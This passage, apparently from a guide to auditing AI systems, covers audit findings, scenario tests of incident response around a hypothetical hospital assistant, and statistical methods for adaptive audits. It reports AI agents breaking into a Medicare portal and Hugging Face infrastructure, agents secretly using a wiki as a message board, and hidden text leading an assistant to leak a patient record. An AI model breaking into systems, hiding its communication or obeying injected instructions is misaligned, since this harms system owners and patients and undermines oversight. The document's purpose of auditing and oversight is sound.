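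The auditors chose the nine algorithms partly because these posed high risks or affected many people, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms were deficient. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), a broader survey by the Netherlands Court of Audit, covered 433 AI systems at 70 organisations. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations didn't know whether the system met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set any goals. They had weighed the benefits against the risks for fewer than half of the 433. They also assessed the risks themselves and had an incentive to rate them low, because systems rated low-risk have to meet fewer requirements.

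A low risk rating can exempt an AI system from detailed review. In September 2026, the Australian National Audit Office reported on AI in the federal health department, including a system that searched doctors' claims for signs of fraud. Staff had rated the system's ethical risk as low in 2024, although it used personal information. Only a medium or high rating would have triggered detailed questions about law, privacy and data, so nobody answered them. In May 2026, a draft privacy assessment noted high-risk factors. The cybersecurity teams didn't know the system was operating.

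In April 2026, the department discovered that 22 AI uses lacked proper approval of their impact assessments, a problem much like the hospital's. It had rated all 55 uses in its register as low risk. An auditor could test such ratings by having someone else rate a sample of the systems without seeing the original ones.

Some of the gaps described in the Australian report were not breaches. For instance, the fraud-detection system was missing from the register, but government policy gave departments until April 2027 to deal with tools they already used.

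### Internal audit at AI developers

An organisation can have its own internal audit department as well as outside auditors who visit occasionally. Internal auditors check governance, risk management and controls, and report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Gomez and colleagues note that this is standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. In 2025, they found little evidence that anyone provided the leading AI developers with such assurance about company-wide governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's embedded assessments of 2026 did not provide it either.

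Gomez and colleagues describe three levels at which internal auditors could work. Auditors could check the model, for example by testing whether its filters block harmful output. They could check the systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. They could also check governance, including who can stop a release and how warnings reach the board. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest, because models and attacks change quickly, and findings about governance to last longest.

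These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the governance rating seems too optimistic. Reporting lines may stay the same for years, but staff can stop following a procedure at any time. The hospital's approval policy didn't change during the six months in which four updates bypassed it. A finding that the policy is well designed might last, but staff compliance needs regular checks.

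Deciding how often to audit is particularly difficult at AI developers, which released major models about every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. An annual audit could miss three releases. More frequent audits give more current findings but take up more of the developers' time. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different areas at different intervals, with some reviews at short notice.

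Companies also have to decide who does the work. Employees can see sensitive material with less risk of leaks, but they may hesitate to criticise their employer. Reporting to the board offers them little protection if a founder dominates it. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive on staff who hires outside specialists when needed. This could also reduce the cost of external audits. If the hospital's internal auditor checked the approvals every quarter, an outside auditor could repeat a sample of those checks instead of starting again.

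### The paperwork objection

Critics object that governance reviews reward organisations for producing documents. Ontario's purchase of AI scribes, which write medical notes from recorded conversations, supports this objection. The provincial procurement agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 vendors, relying heavily on the vendors' own statements. The Auditor General of Ontario found that 11 of the 20 had submitted no independent audit report or security certificate. When vendors did submit a security report, the evaluators checked whether it arrived on time and whether it listed any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI.

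The agency also gave little weight to performance. The accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of the score, compared with 30% for a presence in Ontario. A vendor could have scored zero on accuracy, security and bias controls and still received up to 437 of 530 points, when approval required 371. When evaluators compared the notes with two simulated consultations, they found errors in those from all 20 approved vendors. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.

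The objection is therefore right about reviews that only check whether documents exist, but it applies less to reviews that test how controls work. The Comptroller's test calls in New York would have failed no matter how well the department had written its complaints procedure. Besides documents, the Auditor General's recommendations for Ontario include minimum scores for accuracy and security, evidence of tests for bias, and live demonstrations, whereas vendors had previously produced their notes offline and promised that they hadn't edited them.

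The objection is still partly right, because a control can operate as designed without achieving its purpose. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), who collected 44 reports published under the New York City law, note that even some of the auditors say these bias audits aren't holistic evaluations of hiring tools. An employer can comply fully and still use software that is bad at choosing candidates. At the hospital, the safety officer could carefully approve every update and the assistant could still miss too many urgent messages. A good result on governance therefore can't replace the tests of claims (a) and (b).

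Documents are still useful as evidence of past events, and the auditor couldn't have found the missing approvals without the installation log. But if the hospital responds with a longer approval policy, the auditor should ask for the records of the next 25 updates. If each update still had a 16% chance of going unapproved, independently of the others, the chance of finding all 25 approved would be about 1%.

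## Testing policies and incident response with scenarios

Records of past updates and fault reports cover only what has happened. If the hypothetical hospital's assistant has never disclosed a patient's record, no log can show who would deal with a disclosure. The auditor can instead describe a disclosure in detail and work out from the hospital's rules what should happen next, or simulate a disclosure and watch what staff do.

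### Why complete documents can still fail

Organisations usually write rules for problems they already know, one department at a time. Suppose the hospital has a privacy policy for staff who open records without permission, an IT policy for software faults and a complaints policy for unhappy patients. A reviewer with a checklist would find all three in place. Then hidden text in a message makes the assistant send one patient's diagnosis to another. The complaints team will act only if somebody complains. The privacy officer may think the case belongs to IT because no member of staff opened the record, and the head of IT may think it belongs to the privacy officer because the software hasn't crashed.

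A scenario can expose this gap because it describes a specific event, so the auditor can ask who has to act and under which rule.

### A method for university AI policies

Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, turned this idea into a procedure and tried it on five universities in Western Australia. On 20 July 2026, before judging any case, Poudyal froze the scenarios, the scoring rules and 133 public documents, from AI guidelines to appeals procedures. This prevented universities from improving their results by editing policies midway, and prevented Poudyal from adjusting the rules to suit the results. Before concluding that a university lacked a rule, Poudyal had to search all of its relevant documents, including for synonyms and for the job titles of people who might be responsible.

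The scenarios are grouped into families of three. The activity stays much the same within a family, but the AI system has more authority in each scenario. In the first, augmentation, a person keeps control. In the second, delegation, the system carries out a limited task and a person reviews the output. In the third, autonomous substitution, the system acts on standing authority with little review. In one family, for example, an AI system helps a student privately during a lecture, then attends in the student's place, then represents the student in an appeal. If the rules cover the lecture help but not the appeal, the added authority is a likely reason. Five families make 15 scenarios, and applying them to five universities gives 75 cases.

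Poudyal scored each case from 0 to 3 on six dimensions. The table shows the scores a case needs to count as resolved, meaning the rules themselves settle it.

| Dimension | Question | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Do the documents cover this actor, action and setting? | 3 |
| Authority | Do they name someone who can decide, with criteria, a process and a route for review? | 3 |
| Coherence | Are the controlling documents compatible? | 2 |
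| Procedure | Can the person affected follow a series of steps? | 3 |
| Safeguards | Do the documents protect the rights at stake? | 3 |
| Adaptation | Can the organisation notice changes and revise its rules? | None set |

A case can also pass by "structured discretion", in which a named person decides using stated criteria and the person affected can ask for a review. This requires scores of at least 2 for authority and procedure.

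High scores on some dimensions can't make up for a failure on another. Suppose a case scores 3 on everything except authority, where it scores 1 because the documents mention only "the faculty". The average is 2.7 out of 3, but a student can't find out who decides. A score of 0 or 1 for authority is therefore an outright failure, as is a 0 for scope, procedure or safeguards. A family's breakpoint is its first stage with an outright failure.

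### What the universities' documents covered

The documents gave a complete response in 16 of 25 cases at augmentation, 4 of 25 at delegation and none at autonomous substitution. Poudyal found no direct contradictions between documents. In 50 of the 55 cases without a complete response, the documents named a responsible role only in general terms. In the other five, the response was nearly complete but lacked some required detail. Appointing more committees would therefore help little unless someone also wrote down how those committees should decide.

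The decline was not steady in every family. According to Poudyal's totals, at most two of the five universities had a complete response when a student used AI to help draft an assignment, but four had one when the AI produced the assignment. A ban on submitting AI-generated work is probably easier to write than a rule about how much help is acceptable. An auditor should run every stage, even after finding the breakpoint, because the rules for a later stage may be better.

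Poudyal scored all the cases alone, so the study has no measure of agreement between raters. This is a serious weakness, because the breakpoints depend heavily on one judgement. All 50 authority failures scored 1, and another rater might have given some of them a 2. In 30 of the 50, nothing else failed outright, so a 2 for authority could have moved some breakpoints to a later stage. Poudyal also calls for tests of how much the results depend on the chosen thresholds.

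The study does not show how the universities would handle a real case. It left out internal procedures, which may be better than the public ones, and staff may find sensible answers where the documents give none. Poudyal also warns that the five universities aren't representative of Australia and that the scenarios aren't forecasts. The result for autonomous substitution is unsurprising, since universities have had little reason to write rules for an AI system that argues a student's appeal. Any set of rules will also fail if the scenario is unusual enough. The nine failures at augmentation are more troubling, because students can already use AI in these ways.

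### Three stages for claim (c)

Suppose that, after the gap review, the hospital replaced its weekday mailbox with a phone line that reaches the safety officer at any hour, and gave her access to the off switch. To test claim (c) under these arrangements, the auditor freezes the policies and the contract with the model's developer, then asks the same five questions at three stages.

| Question | A nurse reports one missed message | The developer changes the model without notice | A hostile message causes disclosure of a record |
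|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the problem? | Safety officer | Safety officer | Safety officer, privacy officer and developer each own a part; nobody coordinates them |
| What triggers a response? | The nurse's call | Nothing, because nobody checks for changes | A call from the patient who received the record |
| Who can stop the system? | Safety officer | Safety officer, if she hears of the change | Safety officer, but only at this hospital |
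| What is the deadline? | 24 hours | None | 24 hours to reach the officer; "promptly" for the regulator; none for the developer |
| What record remains? | Call log | None at the hospital | Hospital's message log; the developer deletes its own after 30 days |

The breakpoint is the unannounced change. It doesn't refute claim (c), because nobody has reported a fault. The auditor should therefore report it as a risk that the claim doesn't cover. The hospital could require advance notice of changes in the contract. It could also send the assistant the same test messages every morning and alert the officer if the answers change.

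The disclosure scenario needs more detail because three organisations have to respond. The auditor might set it on a Saturday night and ask the hospital, the developer and the regulator separately what they would do. The developer may blame the hospital's lookup tool, while the hospital may blame the model for following instructions in hidden text. Unless the contract specifies who investigates, the developer's logs could be deleted before the two agree on who should.

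The auditor should also test a scenario that falls just below the legal threshold for reporting. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. If the hospital's policy copies its reporting triggers from the law, a near miss might never reach the safety officer.

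### Following a planted fault

Working through scenarios on paper can take an auditor only a few days and poses no risk to patients, but it doesn't show whether anyone answers the phone. In a live exercise, the auditor plants a fault and records when each person notices it, passes it on or acts on it.

Suppose the auditor places an invented urgent message among the routine ones at 5 p.m. on a Friday. A nurse notices it and reports it at 7.20 p.m. Nobody has told her about the new line, so she calls the IT help desk, whose number is on her screen. The help desk logs an ordinary ticket, and the safety officer sees it at 8.30 a.m. on Monday, 61 hours after the report. When the officer tries to switch off a copy of the assistant, her password has expired. The hospital had passed this stage on paper, but the exercise shows that both halves of claim (c) are false.

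Such an exercise needs several safeguards:

- The auditor uses invented patients and marks every planted item so that staff can remove it afterwards.
- A senior clinician on the shift knows about the exercise, watches for delays to real messages and can end it at once.
- The officer uses the off switch on a copy, or at a quiet hour with extra nurses ready to sort messages by hand.
- Members of the audit team play the developer and the regulator, unless both have agreed to take part, so that nobody files a false legal notice.
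- Managers agree beforehand not to discipline anyone over the result. Otherwise staff may hide their mistakes.

The hospital also has to decide whether to warn staff. If they know an exercise is planned that week, they will probably be more alert, so a good result shows only how well they can respond when they expect an exercise. An unannounced exercise is more realistic but can damage trust, and the clinician has to watch it more closely.

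The test complaints in New York worked similarly. In June 2026, government cyber agencies advised organisations to test their response plans before an incident, according to Cyber Daily, an Australian news site. The same warning told leaders not to assume that existing controls are sufficient, according to a summary by RIMPA (2026), an association for records managers.

Paper scenarios should generally come first, because the auditor can use them to choose what to stage. If a paper scenario shows that the hospital has no way of noticing an unannounced model change, for instance, staging one would only confirm that gap.

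### Accountability and dependence on a supplier

An organisation may also depend so heavily on its AI supplier that it can't use its formal powers. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes strategic red teaming, a method that tests the assumptions behind a board's decision to adopt AI. Two of the method's six parts deal with incidents.

In accountability-boundary testing, the reviewers use decision logs, job descriptions and the supplier's contract to identify who can explain a decision, intervene, override the system, approve its use and repair any harm. At the hospital, they might find that the hospital alone has to answer to a patient whose record the assistant disclosed, even though only the developer can explain why it happened.

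In dependency stress testing, reviewers examine what would happen if a supplier failed. They also consider failures that occur together, and test whether the organisation could recover or switch to another supplier. If the hospital's backup assistant runs on the same developer's servers as the main one, a single fault could stop both.

The same test can show whether the safety officer could use the off switch in practice. Suppose the hospital gets 600 messages a day, 60 of them urgent, and a nurse needs two minutes to sort each one by hand. Sorting them all would take 20 hours, but the nurses have only eight hours to spare. If they read messages in order of arrival, 360 would still be unread at the end of the first day, including about 36 urgent ones. A faulty assistant that missed 8% of urgent messages would miss about five. The officer has the authority to stop the assistant, but doing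 so could delay more urgent messages than the assistant would miss. Before she can rely on the switch, the hospital needs more nurses on call or a quick way to find likely emergencies.

Janssen also has the reviewers grade the evidence for each assumption as documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. In the hospital's live exercise, for example, the assumption that fault reports reach the officer through the telephone line would have gone from documented to contradicted. The reviewers report any withholding of evidence by management as a finding. A board committee commissions the work. Managers may correct factual errors but can't rewrite the findings.

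Janssen acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the method empirically and suggests four ways to do so: reconstructing past failures, giving the findings to some boards but not others, measuring whether reviewers agree on the grades, and running a pilot on a live decision. Reconstructing past failures has a weakness, because anyone who knows how an incident went can write the scenario that would have exposed it. Until the method is tested, it is best used as a source of good questions.

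### The Medicare portal breach

This caution applies to a real incident. On 18 June 2026 (the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The table is based on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament.

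| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's security team finds the email |
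| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 19 September | Nine days after the email, the news has reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator |

OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had given no notice before 10 September.

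OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency, and the news took nine more to reach the prime minister's office. A scenario test would have helped most with the last two delays. An auditor at OpenAI could have asked who must tell a foreign government that an agent has entered its systems, by when, and at what address. The company did have contacts at the top of the Australian government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the notice.

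At Services Australia, the auditor could have asked what happens when a company reports a breach by its own AI agent. After the incident, the government asked its reviewers much the same question. The *Terms of Reference* from PM&C, the department that supports the prime minister, lists reporting thresholds, escalation pathways and the notification duties of AI firms among the review's subjects.

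A live exercise could also have measured response times. The security team said it checked the inbox in a "daily sweep", which suggests a delay of about a day, but OpenAI's email waited almost 36 hours. An auditor could have revealed this by planting an email, then tracked the email's escalation to the minister. Having an incident response plan provides little assurance here. In an audit published in 2024, the Australian National Audit Office reported that 82% of the government bodies surveyed said they had one. The same audit found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing incidents were only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*.

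Scenario tests could not have shown whether OpenAI would choose to give prompt notice, because a company that reports quickly in an exercise risks neither its reputation nor a lawsuit. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported another late disclosure, in which OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board. A legal deadline might change a company's behaviour more than practice would. The review recommended only that the Australian government "consider" making immediate reporting mandatory, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out, although CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported in November that Australia would do so. Legislation is not due until 2027.

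These scenarios also would not have shortened the first 54 days, because they begin when someone already knows about the breach. During that time, neither the portal's operators nor OpenAI noticed anything wrong. To test detection, the agency would have had to let authorised testers break into the portal and see whether its monitoring raised an alarm. OpenAI could have planted a record of similar misconduct in its agents' logs and measured how long its staff took to find it.

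## What a small set of chosen tests can prove

One planted message was enough to refute the hospital's claim (c), but for claim (a) the auditor has to count misses. The number of tests needed depends on how the auditor chose them.

### The rule of three

Suppose the auditor draws 300 urgent messages at random and the assistant catches them all. The true miss rate $p$ may still be above zero, because 300 messages can easily contain no example of a rare failure. The chance of a clean result in $n$ random messages is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

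$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$, known as the rule of three. After a clean result on 300 messages, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that result. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications, and limited it to series of more than 30 patients.

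Drug-safety staff also apply the rule to subgroups, such as patients of one age or gender, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The limits for subgroups are much weaker because each subgroup has fewer cases. If older patients dictate 6% of the hospital's urgent messages, a random 300 will include about 18 of them. Catching all 18 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 15%, by the exact formula, so it doesn't show that the assistant meets the 10% limit for groups. To show that, the assistant would have to catch 29 out of 29, and the auditor would need about 480 random urgent messages to get 29 from this group.

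### Hard cases and convenient stopping

Labelling that many messages is expensive, so auditors tend to look where they expect trouble. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note that AI practitioners often test only 10 to 50 cases, deciding as they go which to try next and when to stop. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it violates two assumptions of the rule of three.

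The rule assumes that every test has the same chance $p$ of failing, and that $p$ is the rate the auditor wants to know. If the auditor picks messages that look difficult, 30 misses in 300 don't mean that the assistant misses 10% of ordinary messages. A result with no misses is just as hard to interpret, because the auditor may have misjudged which messages are difficult for the assistant. Attack attempts have the same problem, because they aren't a random sample from any population.

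The rule also requires the auditor to fix the number of tests beforehand. If the assistant misses exactly 10% of a group's urgent messages, a random batch of 29 will contain no misses 4.7% of the time. But an auditor who keeps drawing new batches until one has no misses, then reports that one, has a 38% chance of getting such a batch within ten tries.

An auditor who wants to find a failure can make the same mistake. The usual tool is a p-value, the chance of a result at least as bad as the one observed if the system meets its threshold. Zhou and colleagues point out that an auditor who recalculates the p-value after every test, and stops once it looks convincing, will eventually conclude that a system fails even if it exactly meets the threshold.

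### Two hypotheses about one audit

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to draw valid conclusions from this kind of testing. Such an audit can test two hypotheses, called here the no-failure hypothesis and the search hypothesis. It can't estimate average performance, because the auditor deliberately avoids average cases.

Let $V(S)$ be the system's success rate on a group of cases $S$, $q$ the required rate, and $\epsilon$ the minimum share of all cases that a group must have to count. Let $S_t$ be the group from which the auditor draws test number $t$, and $m$ the auditor's budget, a number of tests. The hypotheses are:

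- **No-failure:** $V(S) \ge q$ for every group $S$ with a share of at least $\epsilon$.
- **Search:** at some test no later than the $m$-th, the auditor settles on failing groups, so that $V(S_t) < q$ from then on.

For the hospital, claim (a) allows at most 10% misses in any group that makes up at least 5% of urgent messages, so $q$ is 90% and $\epsilon$ is 5%.

The assistant has failed if the evidence refutes the no-failure hypothesis, and has passed this audit if the evidence refutes the search hypothesis. The two hypotheses can't both be true, but they can both be false, as the table shows.

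| Situation | No-failure hypothesis | Search hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Every large enough group meets the threshold | True | False |
| A group fails, and the search settles on failing groups within the budget | False | True |
| A group fails, but the search does not settle on failing groups | False | False |

In the last situation, declaring that the assistant passed is not a statistical error. An auditor who tested only typed messages could correctly reject the search hypothesis while the assistant missed 30% of the messages that older patients dictate. The method limits how often the auditor wrongly rejects a hypothesis, but it can't make up for a poor choice of tests.

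### Betting against the assistant

Suppose the hospital has logs but no labelled test set, so the auditor can't search for the worst-case subsample. A nurse says the assistant seems to struggle with messages dictated by older patients. The auditor draws messages from that group in random order, and the nurses label each one until they have found 20 urgent ones. If one message in ten is urgent, they will read about 200.

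The auditor treats each urgent message as a bet against the no-failure hypothesis. The score starts at 1, like a stake of one dollar. After each message, the auditor multiplies it by the probability of the result if the catch rate were some lower figure $\gamma$, divided by its probability if the catch rate were exactly $q$:

$$E_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{p(Y_k;\gamma)}{p(Y_k;q)}.$$

$Y_k$ is 1 if the assistant caught message $k$ and 0 if it missed. With a threshold of 90% and an alternative of 70%, each miss multiplies the score by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each catch multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 7/9. The table shows one possible run.

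| Urgent messages tested | Misses so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 15 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 19 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 6 | 21.6 |

At a catch rate of exactly 90%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is $0.9 \times 7/9 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1$. At a higher catch rate, the auditor loses on average. Under the no-failure hypothesis, the auditor therefore can't gain on average by betting on any large enough group, whatever the earlier results. So the average final score can't exceed 1, however the auditor chooses groups and decides when to stop. A score with this property is called an e-process.

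A score that averages at most 1 and never goes below zero can't reach 20 more than one time in 20, because those cases alone would pull the average above 1. This gives the limit for a 5% error rate:

$$P(E_\tau \ge 20) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[E_\tau]}{20} \le 0.05,$$

where $\tau$ is the test at which the auditor stops, for whatever reason. In the example, the score passes 20 at the 20th message, so the auditor can stop and report that the assistant fails claim (a). The 5% is the most often that an assistant meeting the claim would get such a report. It isn't the probability that this particular report is wrong.

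The guarantee depends on drawing each message at random from its group. The no-failure hypothesis allows the assistant to do badly on individual messages, or on groups below 5%. An auditor who hand-picks the strangest message each time could therefore build up a high score against an assistant that meets the claim.

The score also doesn't measure the group's miss rate. Six misses in 20 is 30%, but the auditor stopped right after a miss, which tends to make that figure too high. If the auditor had moved between several groups, a score of 21.6 would show that some group fails, but not which one.

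An auditor who is free to stop at any time needs more evidence to report a failure. If the auditor had committed to exactly 20 messages, five misses would have been enough, because five or more would occur only 4.3% of the time at a catch rate of 90%. The betting score for five misses in 20 messages is 5.6, which is below the limit of 20 for that score. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that this limit is stricter than necessary when the number of tests is finite.

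In return, the auditor can continue an inconclusive audit. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain that when promising results lead another researcher to run a follow-up study, the scores from the two studies can be multiplied. If the hospital's money ran out at a score of 7.2, another auditor could continue from that score next month, provided the assistant had not changed. Ramdas and Wang consider p-values better in some rigid settings and scores of this kind better in open-ended ones.

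### When the bet is too bold

If the true catch rate is 70%, the score will typically reach 20 after about 20 messages. A group with a catch rate of 84% also fails the 90% threshold, but the same bet tends to lose for that group. In 100 messages with 16 misses, the misses multiply the score by $3^{16}$, but the 84 catches shrink it by more, leaving a score of about 0.03. With the bet on 70%, the score tends to grow only if the true catch rate is below about 81%.

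A more modest bet, with $\gamma$ at 84%, would have worked better. A miss would multiply the score by 1.6 and a catch by about 0.93, so the same 100 messages would give a score of 5.6. Reaching 20 would still typically take about 170 messages. Small shortfalls take many more tests to establish than large ones, however well the auditor bets.

The auditor doesn't know the true catch rate, so Zhou and colleagues update the bet before each test. The auditor estimates the rate from the results so far and uses the estimate as $\gamma$. The bet stays fair as long as the auditor sets it before seeing the next label. In their experiments, the estimate was a weighted average of many possible rates, with more weight on those that would have earned the most so far.

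A simple version splits the stake equally between bets on 70% and 84%. After the 100 messages, the auditor would have about 2.8, the average of 0.03 and 5.6. But after the 20 messages with six misses, the split gives 14 instead of 21.6, so hedging can take longer to reach a finding than a lucky guess would. An auditor should also never bet everything on one outcome because, as Ramdas and Wang note, a score that falls to zero stays there, whatever the later evidence.

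Auditors may also need time to find the right group. Suppose the auditor spends the first 15 tests on messages sent at night and sees one miss, which leaves the score at 0.09. The auditor then tests 20 dictated messages and sees six misses, but the score rises only to 1.9. If the auditor had put half the stake on a bet starting at the first test and half on one starting at the 16th, the score would be 11.8. Nobody knows beforehand when the search will succeed, so Zhou and colleagues divide the stake among all possible starting points.

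### Why a pass has to wait

A failure can end the audit at any time, but the auditor can't declare a pass before using the whole budget $m$. Zhou and colleagues prove that any rule with a 5% error limit has at most a 5% chance of correctly declaring a pass earlier.

Suppose the budget is 40 tests, and the assistant has caught all of the first 30 messages. The auditor might turn to a failing group at test 40 and stay with it, or might never find one. The first 30 results are the same in both cases, so a rule that often declared a pass after 30 tests would do so just as often when the auditor was about to find a failing group. Each of those passes would be an error.

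The auditor therefore starts a second score at test 40, this time betting that the catch rate is higher than 90%. With an alternative catch rate of 98%, each catch multiplies the score by about 1.09 and each miss by 0.2. If the assistant catches every message from then on, the score reaches 20 after 36 messages, at test 75. One miss would add 20 messages. The auditor also keeps updating the score for failures, and the audit ends when either score reaches 20. Because the two hypotheses can't both be true, the combined chance of a wrong rejection is still at most 5%.

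### How strong the search was

A pass supports a broader conclusion only if the search would probably have found a failing group had one existed. Zhou and colleagues call a search strategy asymptotically consistent if the groups it selects eventually fall below the threshold whenever a large enough failing group exists. They prove that, as the budget grows without limit, such a strategy succeeds exactly when a failing group exists, so a pass in that limit would mean that the system has none.

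An auditor can meet this condition by drawing cases at random and training a model to predict where the system fails, or by using methods that balance testing the worst group found so far against exploring others. A nurse's hunches don't guarantee consistency, but they can lead the auditor to a failing group much faster. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend combining expert knowledge with a data-driven search.

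The theorem is less reassuring for a real audit, because it concerns an unlimited number of tests. It doesn't give the probability that a consistent strategy will find a failing group within 40 tests, or 400. Medicine has a similar problem with studies that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

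The hospital's auditor could measure how well a search finds hidden failures by first trying it on planted ones. On a copy of the assistant, a program could change some correct answers into misses for one group, without the auditor knowing which group. If the search finds the group in only 4 of 20 trials, a pass in the real audit is weak evidence that the assistant has no such failures.

### Failures created on purpose

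Zhou and colleagues' first experiment was much like such a rehearsal. They took 448 difficult science questions and simulated a system's results by giving each question a set chance of a correct answer. The system always met the 85% accuracy threshold in biology and physics. Its accuracy in chemistry was 25% to 40% in one setting, 50% to 75% in another, 60% to 77% in a third, and 92% to 96% in a fourth, where there was no failure to find. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, with a budget of 40 before the test for a pass began, and the researchers ran each setting 100 times.

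The adaptive auditor was a program that had access only to the wording of the questions. After each result, it retrained small neural networks to predict where the system would do badly and used those predictions to choose the next question. It found the chemistry failure much more often than auditors that followed a fixed plan, such as sampling equally from every subject and level. The most successful score combined adaptive bets with a stake divided among different starting points.

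The fixed plans frequently passed a system that was failing in chemistry. Zhou and colleagues call these results mathematically correct, since the system did pass those audits, but warn that people could mistake them for proof of robustness. When no failure existed, every method passed the system at a high rate and none reported a false failure. The adaptive auditors needed substantially more questions to pass the system because they were better at finding the questions on which it did worst.

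An auditor that knew where the failure was could prove it with 15 to 25 questions. The hospital example took a similar number, 20 messages, because the nurse's suspicion was right. Auditors without such a lead would probably need more. Chemistry made up 42% of the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the search would find a group close to the 5% minimum. Varying the budget from 10 to 70 made little difference to how the methods compared.

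According to the appendix, when the program had a fixed pool of questions, it usually chose the question with the lowest predicted accuracy rather than drawing at random from a group. This did no harm in the simulation without failures, where every type of question met the threshold. Copying it in a real audit would be risky, because a system could fail the audit over a few isolated questions.

The researchers also tried having a language model write the questions, for when an auditor has no data. A failure found this way is real, but the group it affects may be rarer in actual use than in the generated questions. A pass applies only to the mix of questions the language model generates.

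### A system that reads clinical notes

The second experiment used a real system, a language model that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as unstable housing or drug use, from clinical notes. People had already annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 answers to compare. The system's answers matched theirs 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% by category. Although the overall rate was above the 83% threshold, 11 categories fell below it.

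Zhou and colleagues ran 40 audits with each method, using up to 400 answers. The adaptive auditor learned from the text alone to concentrate on weak categories, and it tended to draw more often from those with lower accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.84). Among auditors that didn't know in advance which categories were weak, the one using the same version of the score as before detected the failure most often and with the fewest answers.

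Each category makes up only 3.6% of the answers, below the 5% minimum, so even the one with 58% agreement would not count as a failing group by itself. An auditor who cares about single categories has to set a lower minimum. The experiment also tests only whether the method finds failures, because the system really was failing. Whether the method's passes can be trusted on real systems is still untested, and so is its use by human auditors, which Zhou and colleagues leave to future work.

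### What to state before the first test

The auditor has to fix both the threshold and the minimum group size in advance. If the hospital could raise the minimum from 5% to 10% after seeing the results, older patients' dictated messages would no longer count. When a claim doesn't specify these numbers, Zhou and colleagues suggest taking them from regulations or fairness requirements, or testing a range of values to see whether the conclusion holds.

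They recommend a larger budget when the risks are high or the failing groups may be small. They also suggest matching the budget to the number of cases a typical user might try. That would be too lenient for the hospital, where one patient may send a few messages a year but the assistant handles 60 urgent ones a day. A budget of 40 would cover less than a day's urgent messages.

The search can change direction during the audit, but the auditor should state beforehand who will choose the groups, what information they will have, and how they will divide their tests between suspected weaknesses and the rest of the messages. For each test, the auditor should log the group, how they drew the message, and the bet before the nurses' label arrives. Readers can then see whether an assistant that passed was ever tested on a dictated message.

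## Why a result may not hold in use, and when to retest

An audit result describes one version of a system, tested on a particular set of cases at a particular time. The result may become outdated as the hypothetical hospital keeps using its assistant, because the developer will update the model, new patients will join and nurses will change how they work. A result can also be misleading from the start, because the model behaved differently in the test than in real use or because its developers knew the test questions.

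### Changes to the system

The same model can produce very different test results under different settings. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during the kind of cyber evaluation that led to the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this can happen over 100 times less often when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. The figure is OpenAI's own, covers one set of tasks and may be a best case. But an auditor who had tested only the ChatGPT version would have learned little about how the model behaved in OpenAI's internal evaluations.

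Each finding therefore needs validity conditions, which are stated facts, such as the model version, that must stay true for the finding to still apply. Suppose the hospital repairs its lookup tool and its fault-reporting line after the audit, and a retest confirms both repairs. The table shows conditions for three of the audit's findings.

| Hypothetical finding | Validity conditions | How the hospital notices a change |
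|---|---|---|
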